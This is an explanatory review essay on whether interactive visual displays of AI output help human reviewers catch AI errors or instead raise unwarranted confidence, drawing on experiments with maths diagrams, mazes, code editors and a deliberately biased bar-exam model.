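# Do interactive visual interfaces help people catch AI errors, or do they breed false confidence?

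## What an interactive interface is and how error detection is measured

People increasingly check the output of artificial intelligence (AI) through displays they can operate. A radiologist can switch a coloured overlay on and off over a scan, and a programmer can replay an AI agent's changes to code step by step. Designers build these displays partly in the hope that reviewers who can explore the output will notice when the AI is wrong, but researchers disagree about whether they do. A display that looks thorough and responds to every click might also make a wrong output easier to believe.

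The question matters in practice because many rules rely on human review as the safeguard. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) notes that laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for effective human oversight of AI in high-risk settings. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) has warned that adding a person to the process does not in itself improve outcomes.

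In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked undergraduates to check step-by-step AI solutions to maths problems. The students had to say whether each solution was right and, if not, which step was wrong. A problem of this kind might ask for the area in square feet of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long (5 feet by 10, so 50 square feet). Some students read the solution as plain text. Others saw a diagram with boxes for quantities and arrows for the operations between them, and used buttons to move forward or back one step at a time. The problem and a short summary of its numbers appeared next to the diagram, and each number had the same colour everywhere on the screen. If the AI forgot to convert inches to feet, the faulty box would look like the others, and the student would still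 have to do the conversion to notice the error.

Across 125 students, those with plain text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly and those with the diagram 85.6%. The diagram appears to have helped, but how much depends on what differed between the two displays and on what a percentage of correct judgements can measure.

### Form, content and control

An interactive visual interface is a display of AI output, or of the basis for it, that the viewer can change, for example by clicking, filtering, replaying or altering the inputs. A static display shows the same kind of content, but the viewer can't change it. The distinction doesn't depend on how elaborate the display is, so a plain table with a working filter counts as interactive.

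New displays tend to differ from old ones in several ways at once. A designer may change the visual form from paragraphs to a diagram, add content such as a summary or a warning, and give the viewer control over what appears. Zhou and colleagues made all three kinds of change together: they replaced the text with boxes and arrows, added a summary of the numbers, and added buttons. Any of these changes could have caused the gap of twelve percentage points. The study could not isolate the effect of the buttons because it had no group that saw the same diagram, summary and colours without them.

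*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes ReasonDiag, a tool for inspecting an AI's written reasoning. Users can filter the reasoning steps by importance and move between an overview and single sections. The tool also highlights steps that contain errors, so here too, if people find more mistakes with it, the improvement may be entirely due to the highlighting, not the filters. People may also miss mistakes that the tool fails to highlight.

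In *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs*, Wall, Matzen and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on visualization and trust in AI. They treat information about the model, its visual representation and interactivity as separate "knobs" that a designer can turn too far. They argue that interactivity is useful when people can test their guesses about how a model works, but that it can also produce a false sense of agency, which they compare to pressing the dead buttons at some pedestrian crossings. Being able to recolour a scatterplot gives a reviewer some control but doesn't help them judge whether the output is right.

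Control can never be fully separated from content, because using the controls often produces new information. Someone who changes an input and sees the AI's prediction change learns something that a single fixed chart did not show. A fair static comparison would also have to show a selection of those changed predictions.

Content also differs by source. The system's own account consists of explanations, summaries and check marks from the AI under review. Independent evidence is material the AI did not write, such as source documents, raw images or instrument readings. In the bathroom case, the original problem is independent evidence, and the diagram and summary are the system's own account. If the summary gives the wrong tile size, a student who compares the diagram only with the summary will find that the two agree.

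### Catches, false alarms and reliance

A reviewer either accepts or rejects each output, which is either correct or wrong. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that they reject. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance and rejecting a correct one is underreliance, so a catch rate of 40% means overreliance on the other 60% of wrong outputs. The error rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong, which depends on the AI or the experiment, not the reviewer.

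Overreliance and underreliance are both behaviors. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that overreliance is an action, regardless of how the person feels about the system. For example, a programmer overrelies on AI by accepting AI-written code with a security hole despite having the knowledge to act differently.

The two rates have to stay separate because a single accuracy figure depends on the mix of outputs. Each student in the maths experiment saw ten solutions, and nine of them were wrong. A student who pressed "incorrect" ten times without reading would have scored 90%, better than the average with the best display. With only one correct solution per student, the experiment could hardly measure false alarms at all. A more telling result is that students named the faulty step correctly 85.2% of the time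 with the diagram and 66.1% with plain text, which blind rejection cannot achieve. (Zhou and colleagues print an identical overall test statistic for accuracy, for locating the step and for response time. That can hardly be right for all three, so their pairwise comparisons deserve more weight.)

Even an accurate count of acceptances can mislead about the AI's influence, because a reviewer may have reached the same wrong answer before seeing the AI's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten simply counted how often people followed wrong advice and refused correct advice, while another ten measured what people did when the advice contradicted their own first answer. The second approach requires collecting a first answer before showing the advice, and 20 of the 22 studies used this procedure. It measures the AI's influence better, but it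 also makes people think the case through beforehand, which a busy reviewer may never do. The studies are also limited as evidence about experts, because 20 of the 22 tested lay people or crowd workers.

Long AI-written texts are hard to classify as accepted or rejected, because a reviewer may keep a report's argument but strike out two of its facts. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much the final text differs from the AI's draft, or planting errors and recording which claims people verify. Catch rates are most trustworthy when the experimenter knows exactly what the errors are and where they appear.

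### Automation bias

Automation bias is relying on an automated cue instead of checking the other available evidence. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, trace the definition to research on pilots by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in the 1990s. It covers errors of commission, in which someone follows a wrong cue, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because no cue came. Pilots made errors of commission in a simulated engine fire when an automated checklist advised them to shut down the healthy engine. 75% did so, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist. A pilot who overlooks a slow drift in altitude because the autopilot raised no alarm commits an error of omission.

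In either case, Jovchevski and colleagues count a mistake as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available. They would not apply the term to a pilot who follows a bad instruction when no instrument reading conflicts with it. They also distinguish people who never consult the contrary evidence from people who see it and defer to the machine anyway. This distinction matters for display design because putting the evidence one click away might help a reviewer who would otherwise not look, but it is harder to see how it would help one who has looked and still deferred.

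Researchers can easily leave errors of omission out of an experiment. If an AI marks nothing on a scan that shows a tumour, its output is wrong, and a reviewer who passes the scan has missed an error. A catch rate based only on planted false marks does not include such cases.

In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Linda Skitka describes measuring both kinds of error in a flight simulation with 80 students. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, and they learned at the start that the aid could fail but their gauges could not. On six occasions the aid failed to announce a real event. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these events on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed 3.92 of the six on average. Yet the students with the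 aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. The aid helped on the many events where it was right, which outweighed the errors it introduced, so the total score alone would not reveal those errors.

### Why stated trust and actual acceptance diverge

Trust is a person's attitude towards the system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. The link between trusting an AI and accepting its output, errors included, is weaker than one might expect.

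The students in Skitka's study underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its directives were correct when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong directives. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it, and found that the average correlation between the two across people was quite low. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence.

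People's trust in an AI system can differ from how often they accept its output. A trust rating is an overall opinion, while people accept output one case at a time, often under pressure. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people may also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, which has little to do with trusting it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of AI's hallucinations and weak mathematics but still relied on it heavily, largely because asking it was socially easier than asking a human expert.

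People can also say they trust an AI but rarely rely on it. In *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026) had 360 people sort mushrooms into edible and poisonous, with points lost for mistakes. During training, about half of them could change a mushroom's features in an explanation chart and watch the AI's prediction shift; the rest saw the same kind of chart without controls. In the test that followed, people could answer for themselves or delegate the decision to the AI without seeing its answer. They delegated only 35% of decisions, even though their own answers were wrong 44.8% of the time and the AI's just under 20%. Afterwards, most of them reported a tendency to trust the AI. Being able to adjust the chart made no significant difference by itself to stated trust or to how often people delegated. The experiment yields no catch rate, because delegating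 a decision unseen is not the same as accepting an output on the screen, but it does give reason not to infer behaviour from questionnaire answers.

Trust scales are still useful. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for competent AI use, reports that a three-item scale predicted people's intention to rely on a system, but adds that a high or low score alone cannot establish good judgement.

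False confidence is a rise in certainty or trust without a matching rise in correct judgements. To show it, a study must measure both how sure people are and how often they are right. Wall and colleagues describe a clear example from forecasts of COVID-19 deaths. People most trusted the simplest charts, which showed a single line or one shaded band, but were least likely to predict the trend correctly from them. People also had fairly high trust in charts with six to nine separate forecasts and made good predictions from them, so high trust alone does not indicate false confidence.

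### Sensitivity and the criterion

A reviewer can catch more errors by getting better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, or by rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates these two effects. It assumes that each output looks wrong to the reviewer to some degree. Wrong outputs look worse on average, but some errors look fine and some correct answers look odd. The reviewer sets a threshold and rejects every output that looks worse than that.

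Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impression from wrong outputs and the average impression from correct ones. In the basic model, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out, both sets of impressions follow normal curves of equal width, and the unit of distance is their standard deviation. The formula is

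d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z turns a share into a position on the normal curve: z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is about 0.25 and z(10%) is about −1.28. A reviewer who cannot tell right from wrong at all has a d′ of zero. The place where the reviewer draws the line is the criterion, and it expresses a general readiness to reject:

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)].

When rejection counts as the positive response, a lower c means a reviewer who rejects more readily.

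Suppose now that an AI produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and that reviewers check them through three different interfaces.

| Interface | Errors caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Overall accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 90 | 87.0% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| B | 80 | 270 | 71.0% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| C | 40 | 18 | 92.2% | 1.80 | 1.15 |

For interface A, the catch rate is 60% and the false alarm rate is 10%, so d′ is 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53. Reviewers catch 60 errors and accept 810 correct outputs, so they judge 870 of the 1,000 outputs correctly.

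Interface C has the best accuracy and the best sensitivity, but its reviewers miss 60 of the 100 errors. Interface B's reviewers miss only 20, but they also reject 270 correct outputs, and their sensitivity, or ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones, is the lowest of the three. Accuracy is a particularly bad guide here because someone who accepts all 1,000 outputs without looking scores 90.0%, higher than A or B.

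The best interface depends on how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm. C is best if a missed error is less than 3.6 times as bad, A if it is between 3.6 and 9 times as bad, and B if it is more than 9 times as bad. A hospital might well be in that last range, but B would still be an odd choice. Reviewers with C's sensitivity who rejected readily enough to catch 80 errors would raise only about 150 false alarms, compared with B's 270. This assumes that the normal curves hold and that sensitivity stays the same when the criterion for rejecting changes. C's problem is how readily its reviewers reject, and new instructions might do more to change that than a new display.

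Experiments have found displays that shift the criterion without changing sensitivity. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some of the people received AI advice that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was there. Their criterion was 0.19 lower than that of people without AI, 0.34 lower when an explanation came with the recommendation, and 0.21 lower when they could explore alternative readings interactively. A "hit" in this experiment meant spotting a theme rather than catching an AI error, so the result does not translate directly into missed errors. It does show that a display can change the kind of mistakes people make without significantly changing their accuracy.

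More detail can also push a reviewer towards rejection. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used five language models as reviewers and gave them increasingly detailed accounts of how another AI had supposedly checked its work. The models caught nearly every error, from 99.3% with no account to 100% with the most detailed one. But in the most susceptible model, rejections of correct answers rose from 58% to 96%. People may well react differently, and the models were always shown the evidence against each wrong answer.

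The best criterion depends on the situation. In the advice-taking model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), leaning towards acceptance improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can worsen them when the person is more accurate. A reviewer who rarely encounters errors therefore has some reason to reject the AI's output less often.

Researchers and designers hold three broad views on how interactive displays affect error detection. One is that they help people catch errors by reducing the time and effort needed to check whether an output is right. Another is that they breed false confidence, because polish and a feeling of control increase certainty and acceptance more than they improve judgement. The third is that form and control matter little, and reviewers catch more errors only when the display shows them independent evidence.

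## The case that interactive displays help people catch errors

People skip checks that take too much time or effort. A reviewer who could find a mistake with ten minutes of careful reading might still accept the output after ten seconds because forty more are waiting. Optimists about interactive displays think this explains much of the overreliance on AI, which would make overreliance largely a design problem. The time and effort needed to check an output is called its verification cost. If a display lowers it, the same reviewer should catch more errors without becoming more skilled or more suspicious.

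Some of the keenest advocates of interactive displays are software developers. Pike (2026), in *Building for Voice In, Visuals Out*, quotes Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, who argues that AI should answer in pictures because vision is the "10-lane superhighway of information into brain". *What's Software 3.0?*, a summary of a talk by Karpathy, describes a loop in which AI produces work and a person quickly checks it with the help of visual diffs, which mark what has changed in a file. Litt (2025), in *Enough AI copilots! We need AI HUDs*, discusses the researcher Mark Weiser's 1992 complaint about treating the computer as a copilot, and says he would prefer head-up displays, which add information to the view a person is already working in. Willison (2025) picks out two examples, the spellchecker's underline and a debugging display that Litt had AI build. Aviation and control-room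 researchers pursue a similar idea, which they call automation transparency.

These are opinions from practice, but psychologists have studied the mechanism behind them for decades. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI reasoning. Text is linear, so a reader checking the sixth step of an argument has to remember or find the earlier steps it depends on, and working memory holds only about four to seven items. A diagram can show each dependence as an arrow, which the reader can follow instead of having to remember it. Wang and colleagues say this works only if the diagram's structure matches the structure of the problem.

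Navigation can also help people catch errors in outputs too long to take in at once. *When the Chain Breaks* describes a mathematics student who used ReasonDiag on a 97-step solution. When she clicked on the final answer, the tool highlighted the chain of steps behind it. She traced the chain back to the red-marked step where the error began and looked at what that step relied on. The AI had noted that it must borrow one from the thousands column but then left the thousands digit unchanged.

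She still had to make the last comparison herself, and the red marks were a rough guide. In a test on 13 solutions, the detector behind them marked about 80% of the faulty steps, but only about 31% of the steps it marked were faulty. The 16 people who tried the tool rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but without a comparison group, those ratings can't show that people located more errors than they would have by reading. One participant said that working out the cause of an error still took a fair amount of reasoning, so the tool seems to have helped more with finding possible errors than with judging them.

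### Checking as a choice

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) make the fullest case that effort affects whether people check an AI's answer, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They propose that people choose between engaging with the task, either by solving it or by checking the AI's answer, and accepting the answer. In their account, people weigh the effort of each option against what they stand to gain, often without being aware of it. They offer this as a reason why earlier experiments had mostly found that explaining an AI's answer did not help people reject wrong ones. Some researchers had attributed that result to bias, arguing that an explanation raises trust or anchors people to the AI's answer. In one of the earlier experiments, on reading comprehension, going through the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage,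 so the explanation gave people no new reason to check.

Vasconcelos and colleagues don't write this as a formula, but a simple version would be that checking is worthwhile when

e × h × B > k,

where e is the chance that the output is wrong, h is the chance that a check will reveal the error, B is the benefit of avoiding it and k is the cost of the check. If the AI is wrong one time in five and a correct answer earns 50 cents, a check that never fails is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If a correct answer earns one cent, the same check is worth a fifth of a cent and few people would bother. Lowering k is no use when h is close to zero, because a quick check that reveals nothing is still a waste of time.

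The researchers tested their account using mazes with four possible exits, because they could adjust the difficulty. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 cells. Some people saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall. The five studies included 731 online workers in total.

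Without explanations, people accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on easy ones. Drawing the route made no detectable difference on easy mazes, where people could find the exit unaided with little effort. It reduced overreliance on the hardest mazes. The researchers had also predicted a benefit on medium mazes, but none appeared, so the drawing seems to have helped only when the task was very laborious.

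Another group received the route in words ("left, left, up, right" and so on) and had to trace it through the maze themselves. On both medium and hard mazes, they accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the drawn route, and they did no better than people given no explanation. This is probably the clearest evidence for the optimists' view, because the written and drawn routes gave the same information and differed mainly in how much effort they took to use.

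People also accepted fewer wrong answers on hard mazes when each correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. In the final study, people could give up part of their pay for an explanation. Out of 100 credits, they gave up about 17 more for an explanation on a medium maze than on an easy one, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for written directions.

Overreliance was lowest when the drawing showed the route in blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw it, with three wrong answers each. Software that can tell where a route breaks the rules could also decline to offer that route, and few real AI systems can mark their own mistakes so reliably.

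The maze test also favours explanations in other ways, since each maze has one right answer, anyone can recognise a wall, and the drawn route always exposed the error. Before turning to mazes, the researchers had begun two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages, some with the AI's answer highlighted in the text. They stopped both early because there was no sign of a large effect. They suspect that people could skim even the longer passages so easily that the highlights saved little work. That fits the theory, but they arrived at it after seeing the results. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Helena Vasconcelos acknowledges that developers have few explanation methods that take much less work to check than the task itself. The drawn routes were also static, so the maze results support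 the claim that people use checks that take little effort, but they are not evidence about clicking or filtering.

### Hard to do and hard to decide

A later experiment seems at first to contradict the maze results. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people to read short biographies and identify each person as a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested a profession, and about half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the suggestion. The AI was wrong on five of the 19 biographies that counted.

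Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI to help them. If a is the share who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty score is

d = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8.

The 0.2 is there because, with five professions to choose from, the most popular one must get at least a fifth of the votes. d is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people split evenly. The biographies that the AI got wrong had d values from 0.1, where 92% of people agreed, to 0.66, where about 47% did.

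On easy biographies, people who saw the highlights accepted fewer wrong suggestions. This advantage shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies people with highlights tended to accept more. The interaction between highlights and difficulty was significant (p = .039, where p is the probability of seeing so large an effect by chance alone). But the two groups did not differ significantly on the easy, medium or hard biographies taken separately, so the evidence that highlights do harm in hard cases is weak. Wrong suggestions swayed people in both groups, even on the easiest biographies.

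So explanations helped with hard mazes and easy biographies. Zhang and colleagues point out that the tasks in the two experiments were hard for different reasons. A large maze takes more work, but anyone with enough patience can work out the correct exit for certain. A hard biography takes no more work to read than an easy one, but it fits more than one profession. Highlighting the word "hospital" might show the reader why the AI chose "physician" but not whether the person is a surgeon. In the formula, the drawn route lowered k where h was already high, whereas the highlighted words could do little to raise a low h. Many of the decisions people most want help with, such as reading an ambiguous medical scan, are hard in the same way as the biographies.

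Checking computer code is closer to the maze, because a programmer can run the code and see what it does. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier research which found that programmers choose how to check code largely by how long each method takes, and that they run AI-written code less often than they skim it. The researchers built an editor that removed most of the effort of running it. As soon as a programmer inserted an AI suggestion, the editor showed the values that each line produced, and it updated them with every edit. Of the 17 programmers in the study, most of them students, eight used this live display and nine used an ordinary run button.

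In one task, all five AI suggestions were wrong, some of them only in how they broke ties. Three people without the live display accepted a suggestion with this tie-breaking error. One of them had relied partly on a comment saying that ties were broken alphabetically, but the code didn't do that. In another task, three people without the display ran out of time before they could judge the suggestions. Nobody with the display failed in either way. The groups were small, however, and the difference between three failures out of nine and none out of eight is not significant (p = .206 for each task). The display did change how people worked. In the second task, people with it spent a median of 14% of their time in the suggestion panel, compared with 30% for those without it.

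### School maths in four formats

The maths experiment by Zhou and colleagues tests the argument on written AI reasoning, with controls that the maze and biography studies lacked. Besides the diagram, it included two interactive formats with the same buttons, summary, layout and colours. One revealed the text a step at a time, and the other showed the solution as pseudo-code with a list of current values, much like a debugger. Each of the 125 students, from two American universities, used only one format and checked ten solutions of four to seven steps. Nine of the solutions were wrong, each with a different kind of planted error, such as a miscount or a missing step.

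| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step located | Mean time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Stepwise text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

Students using each interactive format were more accurate than those using plain text on both measures. For judging solutions, the difference was clear with the diagram (p = .003) but only just significant with the stepwise text (p = .047). The interactive formats did not differ significantly from one another in accuracy, and no pairwise difference in time was significant. Students using the interactive formats did more accurate work in about the same time, so they spent less time per error found.

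Blindly rejecting every solution would have scored 90% on this mix, but the overall scores still put limits on the catch rate. Students with the diagram scored 85.6% overall, so they caught between 84.0% of the errors, if they accepted every correct solution, and 95.1%, if they rejected every correct solution. The same calculation gives a range of 70.6% to 81.7% for plain text. The two ranges don't overlap, so students caught more errors with the diagram however they judged the correct solutions.

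Students with the diagram located the faulty step 85.2% of the time. A student who rejected everything and then picked a step at random would have been right between a seventh and a quarter of the time. This difference is the best evidence that students with the diagram saw what was wrong and weren't just rejecting more readily.

The evidence on false alarms rests on only about 30 judgements per format. Zhou and colleagues defend the unbalanced mix of right and wrong solutions by saying that a balanced test of all nine kinds of error would have needed 18 solutions and tired the students. That is reasonable, but in everyday use most outputs may be right, and even a slight increase in false alarms could then waste more time than the display saved. The small number of judgements may also explain why no single kind of error showed a significant difference between formats.

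The stepwise text had no diagram, yet it raised accuracy by 7.1 points, compared with 12.1 for the diagram, and raised success at locating the faulty step by 13.2 points, compared with 19.1. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from features the interactive formats shared, such as the summary, the colours, the side-by-side layout or the buttons. A printed page could include all of these except the buttons. Zhou and colleagues logged every click but report no comparison between students who used the buttons often and those who rarely did.

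The students were also well placed to check the solutions. The problems came from a collection for schoolchildren, and every student had taken at least one maths course beyond high school, so they could work out any answer they doubted. Checking was laborious, but every problem had a clear right answer. If interactive displays help by reducing the effort of checking, these are the conditions in which they should help. The result is weaker evidence about cases where the reviewer doesn't know what a right answer looks like.

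### The same reasoning as text and as a graph

Wang and colleagues ran a test that avoids several of these problems. They showed 204 online participants an AI's reasoning, either as text with headings and bullet points or as an interactive graph built from the same content. In the graph, boxes contained claims and lines showed support or objection between them. People could fold away branches and hover over a box to read the full sentence. About half of the participants solved verbal puzzles, such as working out who holds which object after a series of swaps, and the rest chose the missing picture in a pattern. Participants answered each puzzle, read the AI's reasoning and then decided whether to change their answer. The reasoning led to a wrong answer on five of the 15 puzzles.

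On hard verbal puzzles, the graph helped people catch the AI's errors. They ended up with the AI's wrong answer 19.9 percentage points less often than with text, and they overrode it with the right answer 18.2 points more often. On easy verbal puzzles the graph did not help, much as in the mazes. The share of all hard verbal puzzles on which people relied on the AI appropriately rose by only 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. One reason is that the AI was right on six of the ten hard puzzles, so accepting fewer wrong answers had less effect on the total. The graph may also have made some people more likely to reject the AI's answers, right or wrong. Among people who said they enjoy demanding thinking, it led to a larger drop in accepting wrong answers but also a larger rise in rejecting correct ones.

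On the picture puzzles, by contrast, people with the graph did worse than people with text at both levels of difficulty. They corrected the AI's errors 23.3 points less often and rejected its correct answers 18.6 points more often. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the graph and the problem. The graph described the shapes in boxes of text, so people had to keep the pattern in mind while they read. Participants asked for highlights on the pictures themselves.

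People with the graph also spent less time on each picture puzzle, 28.2 seconds against 36.7 with text, but they were worse at finding out whether the AI was right. Time alone is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to verify an answer. People's ratings also ran opposite to their results. They found the graph more satisfying and helpful than text on picture puzzles, but harder work and less satisfying on verbal puzzles, where it helped them catch errors.

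## The case that interactive displays breed false confidence

Pessimists about interactive displays would expect people to like Wang and colleagues' graph more on the picture puzzles, where it made them worse at catching errors. They think a screen full of linked charts leads people to assume that someone has already checked the work, and that following the charts feels like understanding why the answer is right. Reading the charts also takes time and attention that the reviewer could have spent on the original evidence.

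The pessimists can accept that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. But reviewers don't know how likely an output is to be wrong, so they have to go by their impression, and a convincing display may make errors seem rarer than they are.

Suppose again that the AI is wrong one time in five and a correct answer earns 50 cents, so a check that never fails is worth 10 cents. A new display cuts the cost of checking from 8 cents to 4, but it also leads the reviewer to believe that only one output in 20 is wrong. The check now seems to be worth 2.5 cents, which is less than it costs, so the reviewer skips it even though it is still worth 10 cents.

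### Trust junk

Wall and colleagues use the term "trust junk" for visualizations that designers use to raise trust although they have no meaningful connection with the underlying model or data. Examples include a respected organisation's logo next to a chart and a list of papers about techniques similar to those the designer used. The logo and the papers may be genuine, but they don't help anyone judge a particular output.

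Designers can create trust junk without bad intentions. Many of the papers that Wall and colleagues reviewed report that a feature such as an explanation, an extra view of the data or an attractive design makes people trust a system more. A designer who aims for higher trust will count trust junk as a success.

A clean, attractive display is easy to take in, and people may mistake that ease for a sign of quality. One participant in the study of COVID-19 forecasts wrote that a single line or shaded area conveyed more confidence in the prediction models than a busy chart did.

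Showing too much information could have a similar effect. Wall and colleagues expect that when a screen holds more than people want to work through, they will ignore most of it and rely on one simple cue, such as the system's stated confidence or its maker's reputation. Having many views of the data can also lead people to assume, wrongly, that any problem would have shown up in one of them.

People with the illusion of understanding confuse knowing how a system works with knowing whether it is right this time. People may also respond to the presence of an explanation, whatever it contains. Wall and colleagues suspect that a fake explanation may even be easier to present at a convincing level of detail than a real one, because real models are complicated. Feeling in control of the display might strengthen any of these effects.

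Some of these mechanisms conflict over which displays should be most dangerous: simple ones if people are persuaded by how easy a display is to understand, but crowded ones if they are persuaded by how much it shows. Wall and colleagues cite evidence that too much information can erode trust, and that letting people correct a model can lower their trust in it, perhaps because they notice more of its errors. They also cite a study in which the maps people trusted most were not the ones they chose when making a decision. Anyone arguing that interactive displays breed false confidence therefore needs to show which features persuade people, and that people then accept more wrong outputs.

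### Whether looks alone persuade

In *Blinded with science*, an influential 2014 paper, Tal and Wansink concluded that a claim becomes more convincing when it merely looks scientific. Participants read a claim about how well a new drug worked, either as text alone or with a simple graph that repeated it. Mic's *Want to Change Someone's Mind?* reports that 67% of those who read only the text believed the claim, compared with 97% of those who also saw the graph. According to Discover's *People Are More Swayed by Things That Look Sciencey*, the effect may be especially strong in people who consider themselves believers in science.

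Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, suspected that the graph had instead helped people judge how well the drug worked. They ran four replications with 623 people in total. Text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. The chart seemed to help people understand the claim, though probably only very slightly. Dragicevic and Jansen acknowledge that the original effect may appear only under particular conditions, but a gap of 30 percentage points should not have been hard to find again.

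The style of a chart can affect how credible people find it. Song, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Visualizing Trust*, showed 148 people plain bar charts alongside decorated versions of the same data. On a credibility scale from 1 to 7, people rated the plain charts 5.04 on average and the decorated ones 4.34. Charts with cartoon drawings and hand-drawn lettering scored lowest, at 3.76, while charts with realistic images in place of bars scored 4.88.

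In a second experiment, 160 people ranked six designs for each of four topics. Colour raised a chart by about one place compared with greyscale, and hand-drawn lettering lowered it by about 2.75 places. The effect of realistic images is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, they increased credibility, but people rated them slightly below plain charts in the first experiment and ranked them below plain charts on most topics in the second.

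Decoration therefore seems to be a poor way to win trust. Several people said that plain charts looked more serious and professional, and one trusted them because they seemed "more focused on the facts than the design". This is slightly worrying, because most displays of AI output also use neat shapes, standard lettering and a few colours. But Song and colleagues measured only how credible people found a chart's message. Nobody had a wrong answer to reject, so the experiments can't show whether a plain look makes people miss errors.

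### Accurate details about a biased model

The evidence that volume persuades is better, because it includes what people accepted. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) used the records of 20,000 people who had taken the bar exam, the US licensing test for lawyers, to build a deliberately unfair model. The model predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time because most candidates pass, but it was less accurate than predicting a pass for everybody, which would have been right 94.8% of the time.

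Eighty-three lay people, recruited online, each judged whether eight candidates would pass. They all saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a few facts about the model's origin, including the name of a prestigious university. Twenty-eight people saw nothing else. Another 27 also saw figures on the model's accuracy. The remaining 28 saw those figures plus charts comparing the candidate's scores with other people's, and short profiles of three similar past candidates.

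All the added information was accurate, but Correll and colleagues had chosen it to mislead. An accuracy of 93.7% sounds impressive to anyone who doesn't know the pass rate. The charts showed grades and other details that the model didn't use, which encouraged people to invent their own reasons for its predictions. The profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail. The researchers left out measures of how much each detail affected the prediction, which would have revealed how the model worked.

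People who saw the full display agreed with the model on 82.6% of candidates, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups (p = .0025). They also reported more trust in the model, with an average score of 25.3, compared with 16.8 for the group that saw the least. The group that saw only the added accuracy figures scored 20.1, which did not differ significantly from either.

Correll and colleagues also found more overreliance among people with the full display, who wrongly followed the model in 89.3% of errors, compared with 75.3% for the others (p = .008). If "errors" means the model's wrong predictions, people caught 10.7% of them with the full display and 24.7% without it. However, the paper's overall averages for agreement and accuracy fit that reading only if about one prediction in eight was wrong. If "errors" means the participants' own mistakes, the averages are consistent with nearly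 half the predictions being wrong. In that case, people with the full display made a larger share of their mistakes by following the model, but the figures don't give a catch rate.

It is also unclear whether people with the full display got worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones or became more willing to accept predictions, right or wrong. The paper gives accuracy only for all 83 people combined, who judged 66.6% of candidates correctly.

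The extra information also seems to have made people less suspicious. In the group that saw the least, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender in the predictions, more than in either of the other groups. That group rated the model's fairness on race at 3.9 out of 7, while both groups with more information rated it at 4.8. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly. But only three of the 83 people, one in each group, even partly identified what the model relied on.

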